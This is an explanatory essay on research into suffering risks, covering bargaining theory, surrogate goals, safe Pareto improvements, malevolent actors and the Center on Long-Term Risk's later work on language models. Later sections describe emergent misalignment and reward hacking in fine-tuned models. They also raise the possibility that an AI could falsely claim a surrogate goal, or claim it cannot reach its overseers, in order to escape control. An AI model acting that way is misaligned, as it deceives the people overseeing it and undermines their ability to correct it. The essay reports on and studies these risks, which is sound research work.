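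Private information can prevent a peaceful settlement because each side may know its own strength but not its opponent's. Suppose each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong country beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, and equally strong countries have even odds. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win 70 percent of the time. It could announce its strength and ask for more than half the territory, but a weak country would then make the same announcement. So a settlement that always keeps the peace can offer each side only 50 percent of the territory on average. If war brings losses equivalent to 10 percent of the territory, a strong country expects 70 − 10 = 60 percent from fighting and refuses the settlement. If the losses are 20 percent or more, it accepts. These invented figures illustrate a theorem by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay,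 discussed by Clifton, that a peaceful settlement exists only if the losses from war are large enough.

Two sides who know each other's exact strength can still fight if they cannot commit to an agreement. A reply to a reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation sequence illustrates this with preventive war, in which a country that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. For example, it might have a 60 percent chance of winning territory worth 100 today and a 30 percent chance in ten years, and lose 10 by fighting at either time. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 to it. Its rival can promise to leave it 55 forever, but in ten years the rival could take most of that back without provoking a war, because fighting would then be worth only 20 to the weaker country.

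AI systems might be much better than countries at making binding promises, because they could show each other their code. Clifton describes a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs.

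Binding promises also make threats more believable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Clifton feared that AIs, or the people in charge of them, might similarly rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats. Letting the two sides watch each other could stop one of them from secretly building a doomsday device. It could also encourage them to build one, since a threat is less useful if the other side can't see that it is binding.

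Clifton suggests that an agent could make a more careful commitment, to carry out its threat only if the other side refuses a fair split. But the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Consider three possible agreements, where both sides get 0 if they fail to agree:

| Agreement | Value to A | Value to B | Sum | Product | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
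| Second | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

A utilitarian would choose the agreement with the largest sum. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution selects the largest product, and an egalitarian would make the smaller share as large as possible. All three rules are reasonable, but they select different agreements. If A has committed itself to the utilitarian rule and B to the egalitarian one, both will carry out their threats to enforce what they consider fair. Greater intelligence would not obviously help, because neither side is mistaken about the facts.

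### What Clifton asked researchers to do

Clifton wanted people from several fields to work on these problems. Historians and political scientists could study hostage-taking, ransomware, extortion rackets and nuclear deterrence to find out when people make threats and when they carry them out. They could also ask whether a world with one dominant AI would be safer than one with many. A single dominant AI would have no rivals to fight, but studies of international relations gave him reason to doubt that concentrating power is always safer.

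Machine-learning researchers could train AIs to cooperate in simple games. Clifton sketched a general method in which AIs agree on a measure of their joint welfare, watch for cheating, and punish it. The harshest punishment is to hurt a cheater as much as possible forever. This deters cheating in theory but works badly in practice, and it could be disastrous if an AI mistook an accident for a betrayal, so Clifton preferred more forgiving punishments.

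He also called for experiments with people, since humans might control or train the AIs. People often reject an insultingly small share of a sum of money, even though taking it would make them richer. An AI that learned from them might carry out threats that a perfectly rational agent would abandon. In one war game by the political scientist Kai Quek, people went to war much more often when they couldn't enforce their commitments.

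Clifton admitted that research on commitment might help people who make threats. This is a serious difficulty for the programme, because a way to prove that a promise is believable usually works for threats too. He also worried that idealized models of rationality could again be applied too naively, as they had been by some Cold War strategists.

Little of the agenda depends on a particular view about suffering. An economist who had never thought about digital minds could work on most of its questions, which made it easier to find collaborators than it had been for Tomasik. But much of the work could also reduce conflicts that have nothing to do with s-risks, and it barely covers suffering that arises without conflict, such as suffering in scientific simulations.

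### Safe Pareto improvements

Clifton devoted part of his agenda to surrogate goals and asked for better mathematical models of them. Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supplied a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves everyone at least as well off. They call a change a "safe" Pareto improvement if it is certain to have this effect, even when nobody can predict how the agents will play.

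In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each lets a trusted representative decide whether to demand it. A country with an army can invade one without, so both representatives will raise armies whatever else they do. The remaining choice is between demanding the desert and holding back:

| | Second country demands | Second country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
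| First country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country wants to be the only one that makes a demand, and neither knows what the other's representative will do. The two parliaments could still agree to forbid both representatives to raise an army, and to tell them to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3. They could do this by paying the representatives accordingly. The representatives would then face the same payoff table as before, but a clash without armies would harm nobody and would actually be worth 1 to each country.

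If the representatives would have gone to war, they now have a harmless clash, and if one would have yielded, it still yields. Each country gains 4 in the worst case and loses nothing in the others, so the parliaments can know that the change is an improvement without knowing how likely each outcome is. For instance, the original game has an equilibrium in which each side demands with a probability of one quarter. War then happens one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise it to 1.

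Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion. The argument also assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because human diplomats who know that no soldiers will die might well make bolder demands, however their governments pay them.

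As with surrogate goals, each representative treats something harmless as a disaster. Baumann's Alice did this when she came to fear a platinum sphere as much as death. Only Alice, the target of the threat, changes her goals, whereas both sides do in the desert example. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a change by one player can sometimes be enough. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and by default one tries to steal it while the other wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal and adjusts its rewards so that it chooses between two projects just as it would have before. Guarding then becomes pointless, and both owners gain at least one unit in every case that could arise by default.

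The theory also covers changes that involve no new goal. CLR's 2026 agenda on the subject gives the example of simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they would anyway but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. This makes the idea attractive for reducing s-risks. CLR points out that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and that neither has to give up bargaining power.

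However, there may be several safe improvements. The two countries might be able to replace war either with a harmless clash or with a peaceful takeover of the desert by the first country. The first country would prefer the takeover, so the two could come into conflict over which improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise each side to accept whichever improvement the other wants, since both would still avoid war. They also prove that finding safe improvements under their assumptions is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly for all large games.

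Later papers have relaxed some of the theory's requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise never to take certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an outsider who chooses the game and might want to help one player or all of them.

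A harder question is whether each agent would choose a safe improvement for itself. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) consider agents who do have beliefs about what the others will do. The paper's solution resembles renegotiation. For example, one AI might demand 50 percent of the control of a future system, while another demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Both keep their demands, but each adds that if bargaining fails and the other is willing, they will fight without the device. According to CLR's later summary of the paper, agents with suitable beliefs would all choose to do this. Under the best version of the scheme, none would end up worse off than if it had given the others everything they asked for.

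Those beliefs are a weak point. An agent has to expect that its willingness to renegotiate won't make others bargain harder against it, and it has to be able to check what they would have done in other circumstances. Just as people with good insurance sometimes take more risks, an AI might demand 60 percent instead of 50 because a failed negotiation had become less dangerous. Its opponent might then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled how to rule this out. It might be enough for the AI to demand 60 percent whether or not its opponent takes part. A stricter requirement is that the AI demand only what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its opponent would refuse.

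### Malevolent people

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, considers people who might want to cause harm, whereas work on bargaining assumes that the parties would rather avoid the harm they threaten. The paper draws on research into the "Dark Tetrad", four personality traits that tend to occur together: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse) and sadism.

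According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, people with these traits may be both unusually eager for power and unusually good at manipulating others to get it. Hypothetically, if one person in a hundred had such traits and was five times as likely as others to become a ruler, about 5 percent of rulers would have them. Cruel dictators of the past all eventually died or lost power, but a regime with advanced AI to enforce its ruler's wishes might last indefinitely and have far greater resources for causing pain.

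Many people who are not sadists also believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. A ruler who shared this belief could punish enemies on an enormous scale and feel righteous about it. The guide notes that such attitudes have been common throughout history, so we shouldn't expect them to disappear by themselves.

Althaus and Baumann's work gave people interested in s-risks a reason to care about ordinary politics, since stable democracies make it harder for malevolent people to take power. The guide adds measures for AI developers, such as protecting their systems against hackers and having enough internal checks and balances to prevent any single person from taking control. These measures have the advantage that people can carry them out now, and companies and governments have plenty of other reasons to want them.

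The guide suggests that malevolent humans may be easier to stop than dangerous AIs, because we understand other people better. This is plausible if we stop them through institutions that limit everyone's power, but less plausible if we have to identify dangerous individuals, who by assumption are skilled at deceiving others.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering and the guide of 2023

CRS has emphasized values and political institutions more than CLR has. Vinding defended the moral side of its work in *Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications* (2020). According to CLR's guide, the book also argues that reducing severe suffering may be easier than producing an equal amount of good in some other way, a practical argument that doesn't require readers to accept his ethics. Vinding wants advocates to offer neglected arguments and thought experiments in a way that open-minded opponents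 would welcome. Otherwise, as Tomasik had warned, rival campaigns may cancel each other out.

Vinding turned to political systems in *Reasoned Politics* (2022). Baumann published *Avoiding the Worst*, an introduction to s-risks for general readers, the same year. CRS has also studied how to reduce political polarization. Less polarization could help protect digital minds because compromise gives minorities some influence. If 10 percent of voters cared about digital minds and nobody else had strong feelings about them, a parliament used to making deals might grant that minority protections that imposed little on others, whereas a parliament in which the winning side takes everything would have no reason to.

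In 2023 CLR published Anthony DiGiovanni's guide, which brings the work of both groups together. It distinguishes targeted approaches, which try to block a particular path to an s-risk, from broad ones, which try to make many kinds of s-risk less likely:

| Approach | Class | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AIs that avoid destructive conflict and near misses | Targeted | Removes two ways in which AI could cause suffering |
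| Some research on decision theory | Targeted | Helps predict when advanced AIs will cooperate |
| Coordination and security at AI companies | Targeted | Reduces racing and protects AI from malevolent people |
| Studying whether aliens will settle space | Targeted | Shows what would happen if humans stayed at home |
| Moral norms against risking vast suffering | Broad | Makes powerful people less willing to cause or allow it |
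| Political institutions that encourage compromise | Broad | Gives influence to people who care about powerless beings |
| Building up knowledge for later generations | Broad | Lets people with better information act sooner |

The guide treats the distinction between targeted and broad measures as a matter of degree. A targeted measure changes few things, so it has fewer chances to cause unexpected harm. But it is useless if the danger it targets never arises, and people who analyse one scenario in detail tend to overestimate how much they can do about it. A broad measure can help even against dangers nobody has thought of, but its effects are harder to trace, and some of them may be bad. For example, people who take up suffering-focused ethics might try to reduce as much suffering as possible based on a crude picture of the world, and make things worse.

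Coordination between AI companies shows how the two can overlap. If companies train their AIs separately, the AIs may end up with incompatible standards of fairness, as in the table of three agreements above. The companies could prevent this by agreeing on a standard beforehand. If they were not racing each other, they would also have more time for precautions against unlikely disasters, which would help in many scenarios.

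The guide describes institutional reform as especially useful if the conditions for s-risks will not become fixed soon. Someone who expects superintelligent AI within a few years has more reason to work on AI design, because political cultures usually take longer than that to change.

### From game theory to language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk changed direction again in 2025. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Clifton stepped down as executive director that January. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over, and after Taylor left in August, Niels Warncke led the experimental work. Theorists continued to study safe Pareto improvements, while the experimenters turned to the "personas", or characters, that language models can take on.

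They were especially interested in "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave maliciously in general. This has happened in a few cases. In the best-known one, models that learned to write insecure code without warning the user then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

CLR's researchers contributed to the original paper on the subject. They also worked on a study in which the training examples showed "reward hacking", where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In another case study, a model became misaligned although its training examples contained no misaligned behaviour. If that result holds more widely, developers can't prevent the problem just by removing bad examples from the training data.

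These experiments matter for s-risks because a malicious AI might seek out ways to hurt people, whereas most of the AIs in the early literature caused suffering through indifference. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure. So far, what chatbots write and do in tests shows that training can produce malice by accident, but not that a malicious persona would survive in a far more capable system or lead it to create suffering minds.

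The researchers also led work on a remedy, which they call "inoculation prompting". During training, developers add an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction rather than as a general habit, so it is less likely to misbehave when the instruction is later left out. CLR reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found the technique effective against reward hacking and the wider misalignment that follows from it.

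In unpublished work, CLR has looked for kinds of training that make models spiteful. One study is about whether a model becomes spiteful after reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where the players' scores always add up to the same number, so one player can gain only if another loses. A model trained on these games might learn to value others' losses even in situations where everyone could gain. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded the work.

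The results of these experiments resemble a possibility raised in the 2023 guide, that training might select for malevolence in AIs much as evolution selected for it in some humans. The experiments have also brought s-risk researchers closer to mainstream AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no special focus on s-risks, have both published follow-up work on emergent misalignment.

### CLR's plans for safe Pareto improvements

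The theorists' plans have become more practical too. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably discover and use safe Pareto improvements on their own. It is more worried that earlier AIs, or the people in charge of them, will accidentally make this impossible. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human permission. This is a sensible rule, but if a war between AIs killed all the humans, nobody could give the AI permission to adopt a surrogate goal. CLR would add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach anyone.

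AI companies may also hesitate because of this exception. An AI that wanted to escape human control could claim that its new goal was a surrogate, or that it couldn't reach its overseers. CLR thinks the added danger would be minimal. Developers who already struggle to keep an AI's goals stable may disagree, particularly since they would be accepting that danger to prevent a conflict that may never happen.

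CLR plans to test whether current language models would make this kind of mistake. One test will check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. Others will check whether models understand safe Pareto improvements and notice when one would be useful. CLR plans to start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. It will also try simple remedies, such as giving the models good explanations to read.

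CLR intends to share the results with safety teams at AI companies, although it acknowledges that the results may be weak evidence about future systems. It also warns that training AIs to avoid hasty commitments could delay useful ones. A third part of the plan is to hand some of the theoretical work to AI assistants. So far CLR has found them mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty of background material, so it is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can trust them with.

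### What became of the early ideas

Surrogate goals have developed furthest of the ideas from 2016 to 2018. They have a mathematical theory, and in 2026 Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran a first test of the threatened party's side on language models. The theory does not yet fully explain why every party would take part.

Lukas Gloor's backup goals and dummy goals, by contrast, seem to have disappeared. The 2023 guide doesn't recommend them, and they are not in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) plans for 2026. A near miss has happened on a small scale at OpenAI. CLR recounts that researchers there meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could. This was the misplaced minus sign that Yudkowsky and others had worried about. The accident was harmless, and it shows that the mistake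 is easy to make, but we can't infer from it how likely the mistake would be to go unnoticed in a powerful system.

The purpose of research on cooperation with distant civilizations has changed. Oesterheld had argued that people should already act on the idea, whereas CLR's recent work mostly aims to keep future AIs from making disastrous mistakes when they reason about such deals. In 2025 CLR wrote up parts of an "overseer's manual" on the subject for other researchers.

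Some of this work goes beyond research. Developers can already use inoculation prompting, and companies can protect their systems against theft without settling any question about digital minds. CLR began drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements for AI companies in 2025 and planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. But most of the "interventions" in the literature are still proposals or subjects for study, and there is no sign yet that a company has built safe Pareto improvements into a product. CLR is still studying how its proposals could backfire and under what conditions they would be safe to carry out.

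## Why so few people worked on it

FRI spent nothing in 2013, its first year, because volunteers did all the work. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to *Transparency*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's finance page. In the neighbouring field of AI risk, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. GiveWell called both organisations relatively small, though each had a budget about 35 times FRI's 2014 spending.

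### The size of the field

The sums below cover the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) and its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The 2016 figures come from FRI's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*. The later figures come from CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) and its entry in the Charity Commission's register of English charities, *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

| Period | Income | Spending |
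|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | $28,422 |
| 2016 | CHF 565,148 | CHF 245,154 |
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3,375,081 | £1,720,947 |
| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 |

In 2016, FRI spent about a quarter of what MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute had spent in 2015, with a Swiss franc worth about a dollar. Its payroll was CHF 105,020, enough to pay one or two people at ordinary Swiss wages.

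CLR's later spending totals make it look larger than it was. In 2023, 36 percent of its spending went on rent, maintenance and depreciation, partly because it had decided to leave its London office and had to write off improvements to it. Staff costs were £937,419, less than half the total.

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. Its profile is undated, but at least part of it was written in 2022 or later, because it recommends Baumann's 2022 book. The estimate is plausible, since CLR, one of only two organizations that 80,000 Hours lists as central to the field, had 17 employees in 2024, some of them in operations.

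The field was also closely knit. In June 2017, the month of Daniel's talk, Gloor, Althaus, Oesterheld, Daniel and Baumann held five of the eight board seats at the Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's parent organization. Together they wrote much of the early literature on s-risks. Daniel had said that FRI was the only organization focused on the subject, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk* describes it as the only one within effective altruism.

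### Money, and people to spend it on

The accounts only partly support the idea that a lack of money kept the field small. FRI took in more than twice what it spent in 2016, and CLR's income in 2023 was about one and a half times its spending. Small charities need reserves, and CLR wanted enough to cover six to twelve months, but an organization with plenty of suitable people to hire would probably have saved less.

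CLR's grants to others suggest the same thing. *CLR Budget 2023* lists £150,000 in planned grants from a special fund for 2023. The fund made three grants totalling £31,533, and CLR's former parent organization paid for four more, worth £63,900, on CLR's recommendation. The fund still had £128,044 at the end of the year, perhaps because CLR had strict standards or because there were few good applicants.

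Training new researchers takes time from experienced ones, and there were few of them. The summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), its main training programme, took ten people in 2023. In 2025 it received a record number of applications but took only four people so that each would have good mentoring, according to CLR's review of that year. CLR then hired one of them, but departures can easily offset so small a gain, and two of its leaders stepped down or left that year.

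Money did matter at times. Because of a funding shortfall, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cut its planned spending on salaries by a third, from £1,068,070 in *CLR Budget 2022* to £718,366 for 2023. Its planned travel budget fell from £68,200 to £12,500. CLR eventually received about £1 million more in 2023 than it had budgeted for, but by then it had spent part of the year planning for a much smaller organization.

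The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received most of its money through a few institutions. In 2023 grants made up more than 99 percent of its donations, and direct gifts from individuals came to £8,904. The true share from individuals was probably larger, since some gave through the Effective Altruism Foundation. An earlier edition of CLR's *Transparency* lists its major sources of funding, starting with people who had pledged part of their income to charity. The others included Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Community Foundation for Ireland. CLR's 2023 accounts also list Polaris Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that CLR had advised on Polaris's grants, and the current list of funders includes Macroscopic Ventures.

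The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had so few large donors that one donor's decision could change its plans for a year. Clifton wrote on the EA Forum that CLR hoped to raise $770,000 to meet its target for 2024. *CLR Budget 2024* set out spending plans ranging from $2.86 million to $3.75 million.

### An unpopular morality

Many people associate s-risks with negative utilitarianism, which philosophers have often dismissed since Smart argued that it could oblige a ruler to destroy the world. The early researchers did mostly come to the subject because they gave suffering special priority. If only people with that view put s-risks first, the field will stay small while they are rare.

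People with other values also have reasons to care about s-risks. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a common view that each extra miserable life is as bad as the last, while extra happy lives add less and less value. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of happy lives grows with the square root of their number. If a civilization becomes a hundred times as large, the value of its happy lives grows tenfold and the badness of its miserable lives a hundredfold. Someone with this view may be content with a small civilization but alarmed by a large one. Others may think it wrong to take a foreseeable risk of terrible harm to beings who get nothing in return.

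But most of these people have other concerns, and they can care about a problem without making it their career. Suppose 1,000 altruists each work on the problem they consider most important. If 950 put extinction first and 50 put s-risks first, only 50 will work on s-risks, even if all the others rank s-risks a close second. This may be why some people who were persuaded that almost everyone should care about s-risks did not go on to work on them.

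Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from participants. The Felicifia author, for example, guessed that most new recruits would choose some other cause. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who considered working on s-risks and decided against it.

### Thought to be unlikely

80,000 Hours says it focuses more on extinction partly because it thinks outcomes worse than extinction have a low probability. It lists work on s-risks as "sometimes recommended" and says it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas. Because it advises people on how to do good with their careers, its opinion probably affects how many of them enter the field.

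Its staff mention two reasons for optimism: there may be strong incentives to prevent vast suffering, and agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. They cite slavery, factory farming and the lives of wild animals as reasons for doubt. The incentives argument is weakest for the victims s-risk researchers worry about most. Chickens have a strong incentive to avoid cages but no influence over the people who build them, and digital minds might have no influence either.

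Many s-risk researchers agree that the worst s-risks are unlikely. CLR's guide accepts that they seem much less likely than extinction, and says this limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects a very good future. People disagree about whether the severity of these risks, and the small number of people working on them, make up for their low probability.

80,000 Hours admits that it is hard to know how likely s-risks are because so few people have studied them. A low estimate may therefore persist partly because it discourages people from doing the research that could test it, though more research might also confirm it.

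### Existential risk and extinction

Althaus and Gloor complained about people using "existential risk" to mean extinction. People who do this may think that work on existential risk already covers every terrible future, and so see no need for a separate field.

GiveWell's overview shows how attention was distributed in 2015. Loss of control over AI, which could lead to human extinction, came first. GiveWell also considered the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control, and noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made these dangers a major focus. It listed the moral standing of advanced AI systems, which is closely related to whether they can suffer, among a few other concerns it had not examined in depth.

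Donors mostly heard about extinction, but they may have understood how it differs from s-risks and thought it more likely. 80,000 Hours clearly distinguishes the two and still prefers to work on extinction. Confusing the two probably delayed some people's first encounter with s-risks, but it can't explain why others who knew about s-risks chose something else.

### Doubts about affecting the far future

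Some people stay away because they doubt that anyone can predictably change what happens thousands of years from now. Suppose that a reformer founds an institution to protect powerless beings, and that in each century it has a 90 percent chance of surviving with its purpose intact. The chance that it will still be doing its work after 10,000 years is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027, or about 1 in 38,000.

The institution might also do harm if a later government used it for the opposite purpose, or if it failed and discredited the cause. This uncertainty is called the problem of cluelessness.

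The main reply is that the world could soon enter a lasting condition, or "persistent state". Suppose it could enter either state A or state B, that A is much more likely to lead to s-risks, and that people can predictably make B more likely. To reduce s-risks, they would then only have to predict the near term.

Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of an s-risk in states A and B, and let *d* be the amount of probability that an action moves from A to B. The action reduces the probability of an s-risk by

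d × (a − b).

If *a* is 5 percent, *b* is 1 percent and *d* is 0.1 percentage points (all invented figures), the result is 0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. This is small, but it does not shrink over the centuries.

The calculation assumes that we know which state is worse. Let *c* be the probability that we have identified it correctly, and suppose that if we are wrong, the two states are simply the other way round. The expected reduction is then

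d × (a − b) × (2c − 1).

If *c* is 0.6, only a fifth of the benefit remains. If it is 0.5, nothing remains, and below that the action does more harm than good. The reply therefore replaces a hopeless forecasting problem with a very hard one. CLR's guide also warns that the world might drift into a bad state gradually, in which case there may be no good moment to intervene.

Advanced AI is the guide's main example of how a persistent state could begin. An AI with fixed aims would normally try to keep them, because it would judge any plan to change them by those same aims. Making cruel or careless aims less likely requires understanding how developers will train AI in the coming years or decades. This is still difficult, but people can study today's systems and quickly find out if they have misunderstood them.

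People could also leave the problem to later generations, who will know more about the dangers, and meanwhile promote norms against risking immense suffering. This requires less foresight about particular technologies, but it still requires knowing that the norms will last and that people will not use them to justify something terrible.

In their report for 2023, CLR's trustees listed strategic uncertainty about which research is most promising as the first of their key risks. 80,000 Hours advises people to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantial in it. The advice is sensible, but it makes the work less attractive to someone who wants to see results.

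Cluelessness cannot fully explain why this field is smaller than its neighbours, because people who work to prevent extinction also hope to influence the far future. They do have the advantage that extinction is a persistent state that everyone can tell apart from survival. A person who wants humanity to survive this century can largely ignore what happens in later ones, at least if she already thinks survival is good. Someone who wants to prevent suffering on distant planets has to ask what kind of civilization will survive.

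### An unpleasant subject

Althaus and Gloor worry that the unpleasantness of the subject discourages people, which may well be true of some donors and researchers. The remoteness of the work could be just as discouraging. Plenty of people work with dying children or victims of torture, but they can see whom they have helped. Someone who reduces the chance of an s-risk may have nothing to show for it even if she succeeds, since the suffering she prevented was never likely to happen.

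CLR's trustees list staff retention as one of the charity's main risks and arrange regular checks on staff satisfaction. Small organizations of every kind worry about losing staff, so this is weak evidence about how thinking about suffering affects people. The record number of applications in 2025 suggests that the subject doesn't repel everyone. There is more evidence that CLR lacked time to train people than that it lacked people willing to face the subject.

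### Work that outsiders do not see

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says its researchers have shared internal documents with selected outsiders, but much of their recent work on when and how to intervene against s-risks is not public. This work includes ways to tell whether a measure that seems helpful would make things worse. Clifton's worry about helping people who make threats would be a good reason not to publish some of CLR's research. But CLR does not say that all its unpublished work is dangerous, and some of it may just be unfinished.

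Caution may have kept certain ideas from potential researchers, but CLR has not hidden the field itself. In early 2023 it ran an online introduction to s-risks for 24 people, and its plans for 2024 included conference talks and another introductory course. It also publishes its budgets and openly asks for donations.

Little academic work appears under the name "s-risks". In its report for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives three examples of internet forum posts and two of papers presented at academic events. One paper is about safe Pareto improvements, and the other tests how well language models cooperate in a version of the board game Diplomacy. Neither has "suffering" in its title, and an academic might read both without learning that anyone studies s-risks.

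The small amount of published work probably discourages young academics, who need journals that will accept their papers and departments that will hire them. FRI could offer neither. It was a registered club in Switzerland whose parent organization managed its finances, while the Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford University. CLR later tried to make it easier for academics to work in the field. One of its 2023 grants paid for an academic to teach less and spend more time researching cooperation between AI systems.

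But MIRI did not belong to a university either, and its budget was about the same as the Future of Humanity Institute's. It also found people to hire, and its research team grew from three to six in 2015, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). A group could evidently grow outside academia if enough donors and researchers thought its problem was urgent.

The field may also look smaller than it is because other people do some of its work. CLR's guide gives the example of political polarization, which many people try to reduce for the sake of better government. If polarization makes s-risks more likely, these people also help prevent s-risks without meaning to. Research on AI alignment and cooperation overlaps with s-risk research even more. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and 5 percent of their effort happens to reduce s-risks. Their contribution would equal that of 50 people working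 on s-risks full time, the upper end of 80,000 Hours' estimate for the whole field.

These figures are invented, and the real share could be much smaller. 80,000 Hours thinks that only some work on AI risk bears directly on s-risks. Work on alignment might even increase the danger of a near miss. Because of the overlap, the number of explicit s-risk researchers is a poor measure of how much work is being done on the problem, but we can't work out the real amount from the overlap either.

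The overlap also weakens an argument for joining the field. Participants often cite neglect as a reason to work on s-risks or donate, so they have some incentive to use a narrow definition when counting who already works on them. The argument is strongest for projects that nobody else would take on, such as designing surrogate goals, and weaker for making AI systems generally safer.

### What the timing suggests

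Unpopular values, an unpleasant subject and doubts about the far future were all present in 2013 and remain today, yet the field has grown. CLR spent about $3 million in 2024, at that year's exchange rates, roughly a hundred times what FRI spent in 2014. The number of people grew much less, because FRI had relied on volunteers. These causes can help explain why the field is still small, but something else must have changed to let it grow.

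The new name probably did not cause the early growth. FRI's spending rose almost ninefold between 2014 and 2016, but Althaus and Gloor published their essay only in September 2016, and Daniel gave his talk the following June. If confusion between existential risk and extinction had been the main obstacle, most of the growth should have come after people had a word for the difference.

Rising interest in AI is a better explanation. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research on AI safety, about 350 times FRI's spending in 2014. MIRI doubled its research team in 2015, and the Future of Humanity Institute grew by a third in 2016. FRI was studying some of the same technology and could draw on the same donors and researchers. It also started much later than MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so its age accounts for some of the gap in 2015.

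CLR's income fell by 24 percent between 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. This suggests that the level of interest in AI was not the only cause, although one year's figures from a charity with so few large donors are weak evidence. The fall is what one would expect if most people who worry about AI put other dangers first, and if those who put s-risks first can train only a handful of successors each year.
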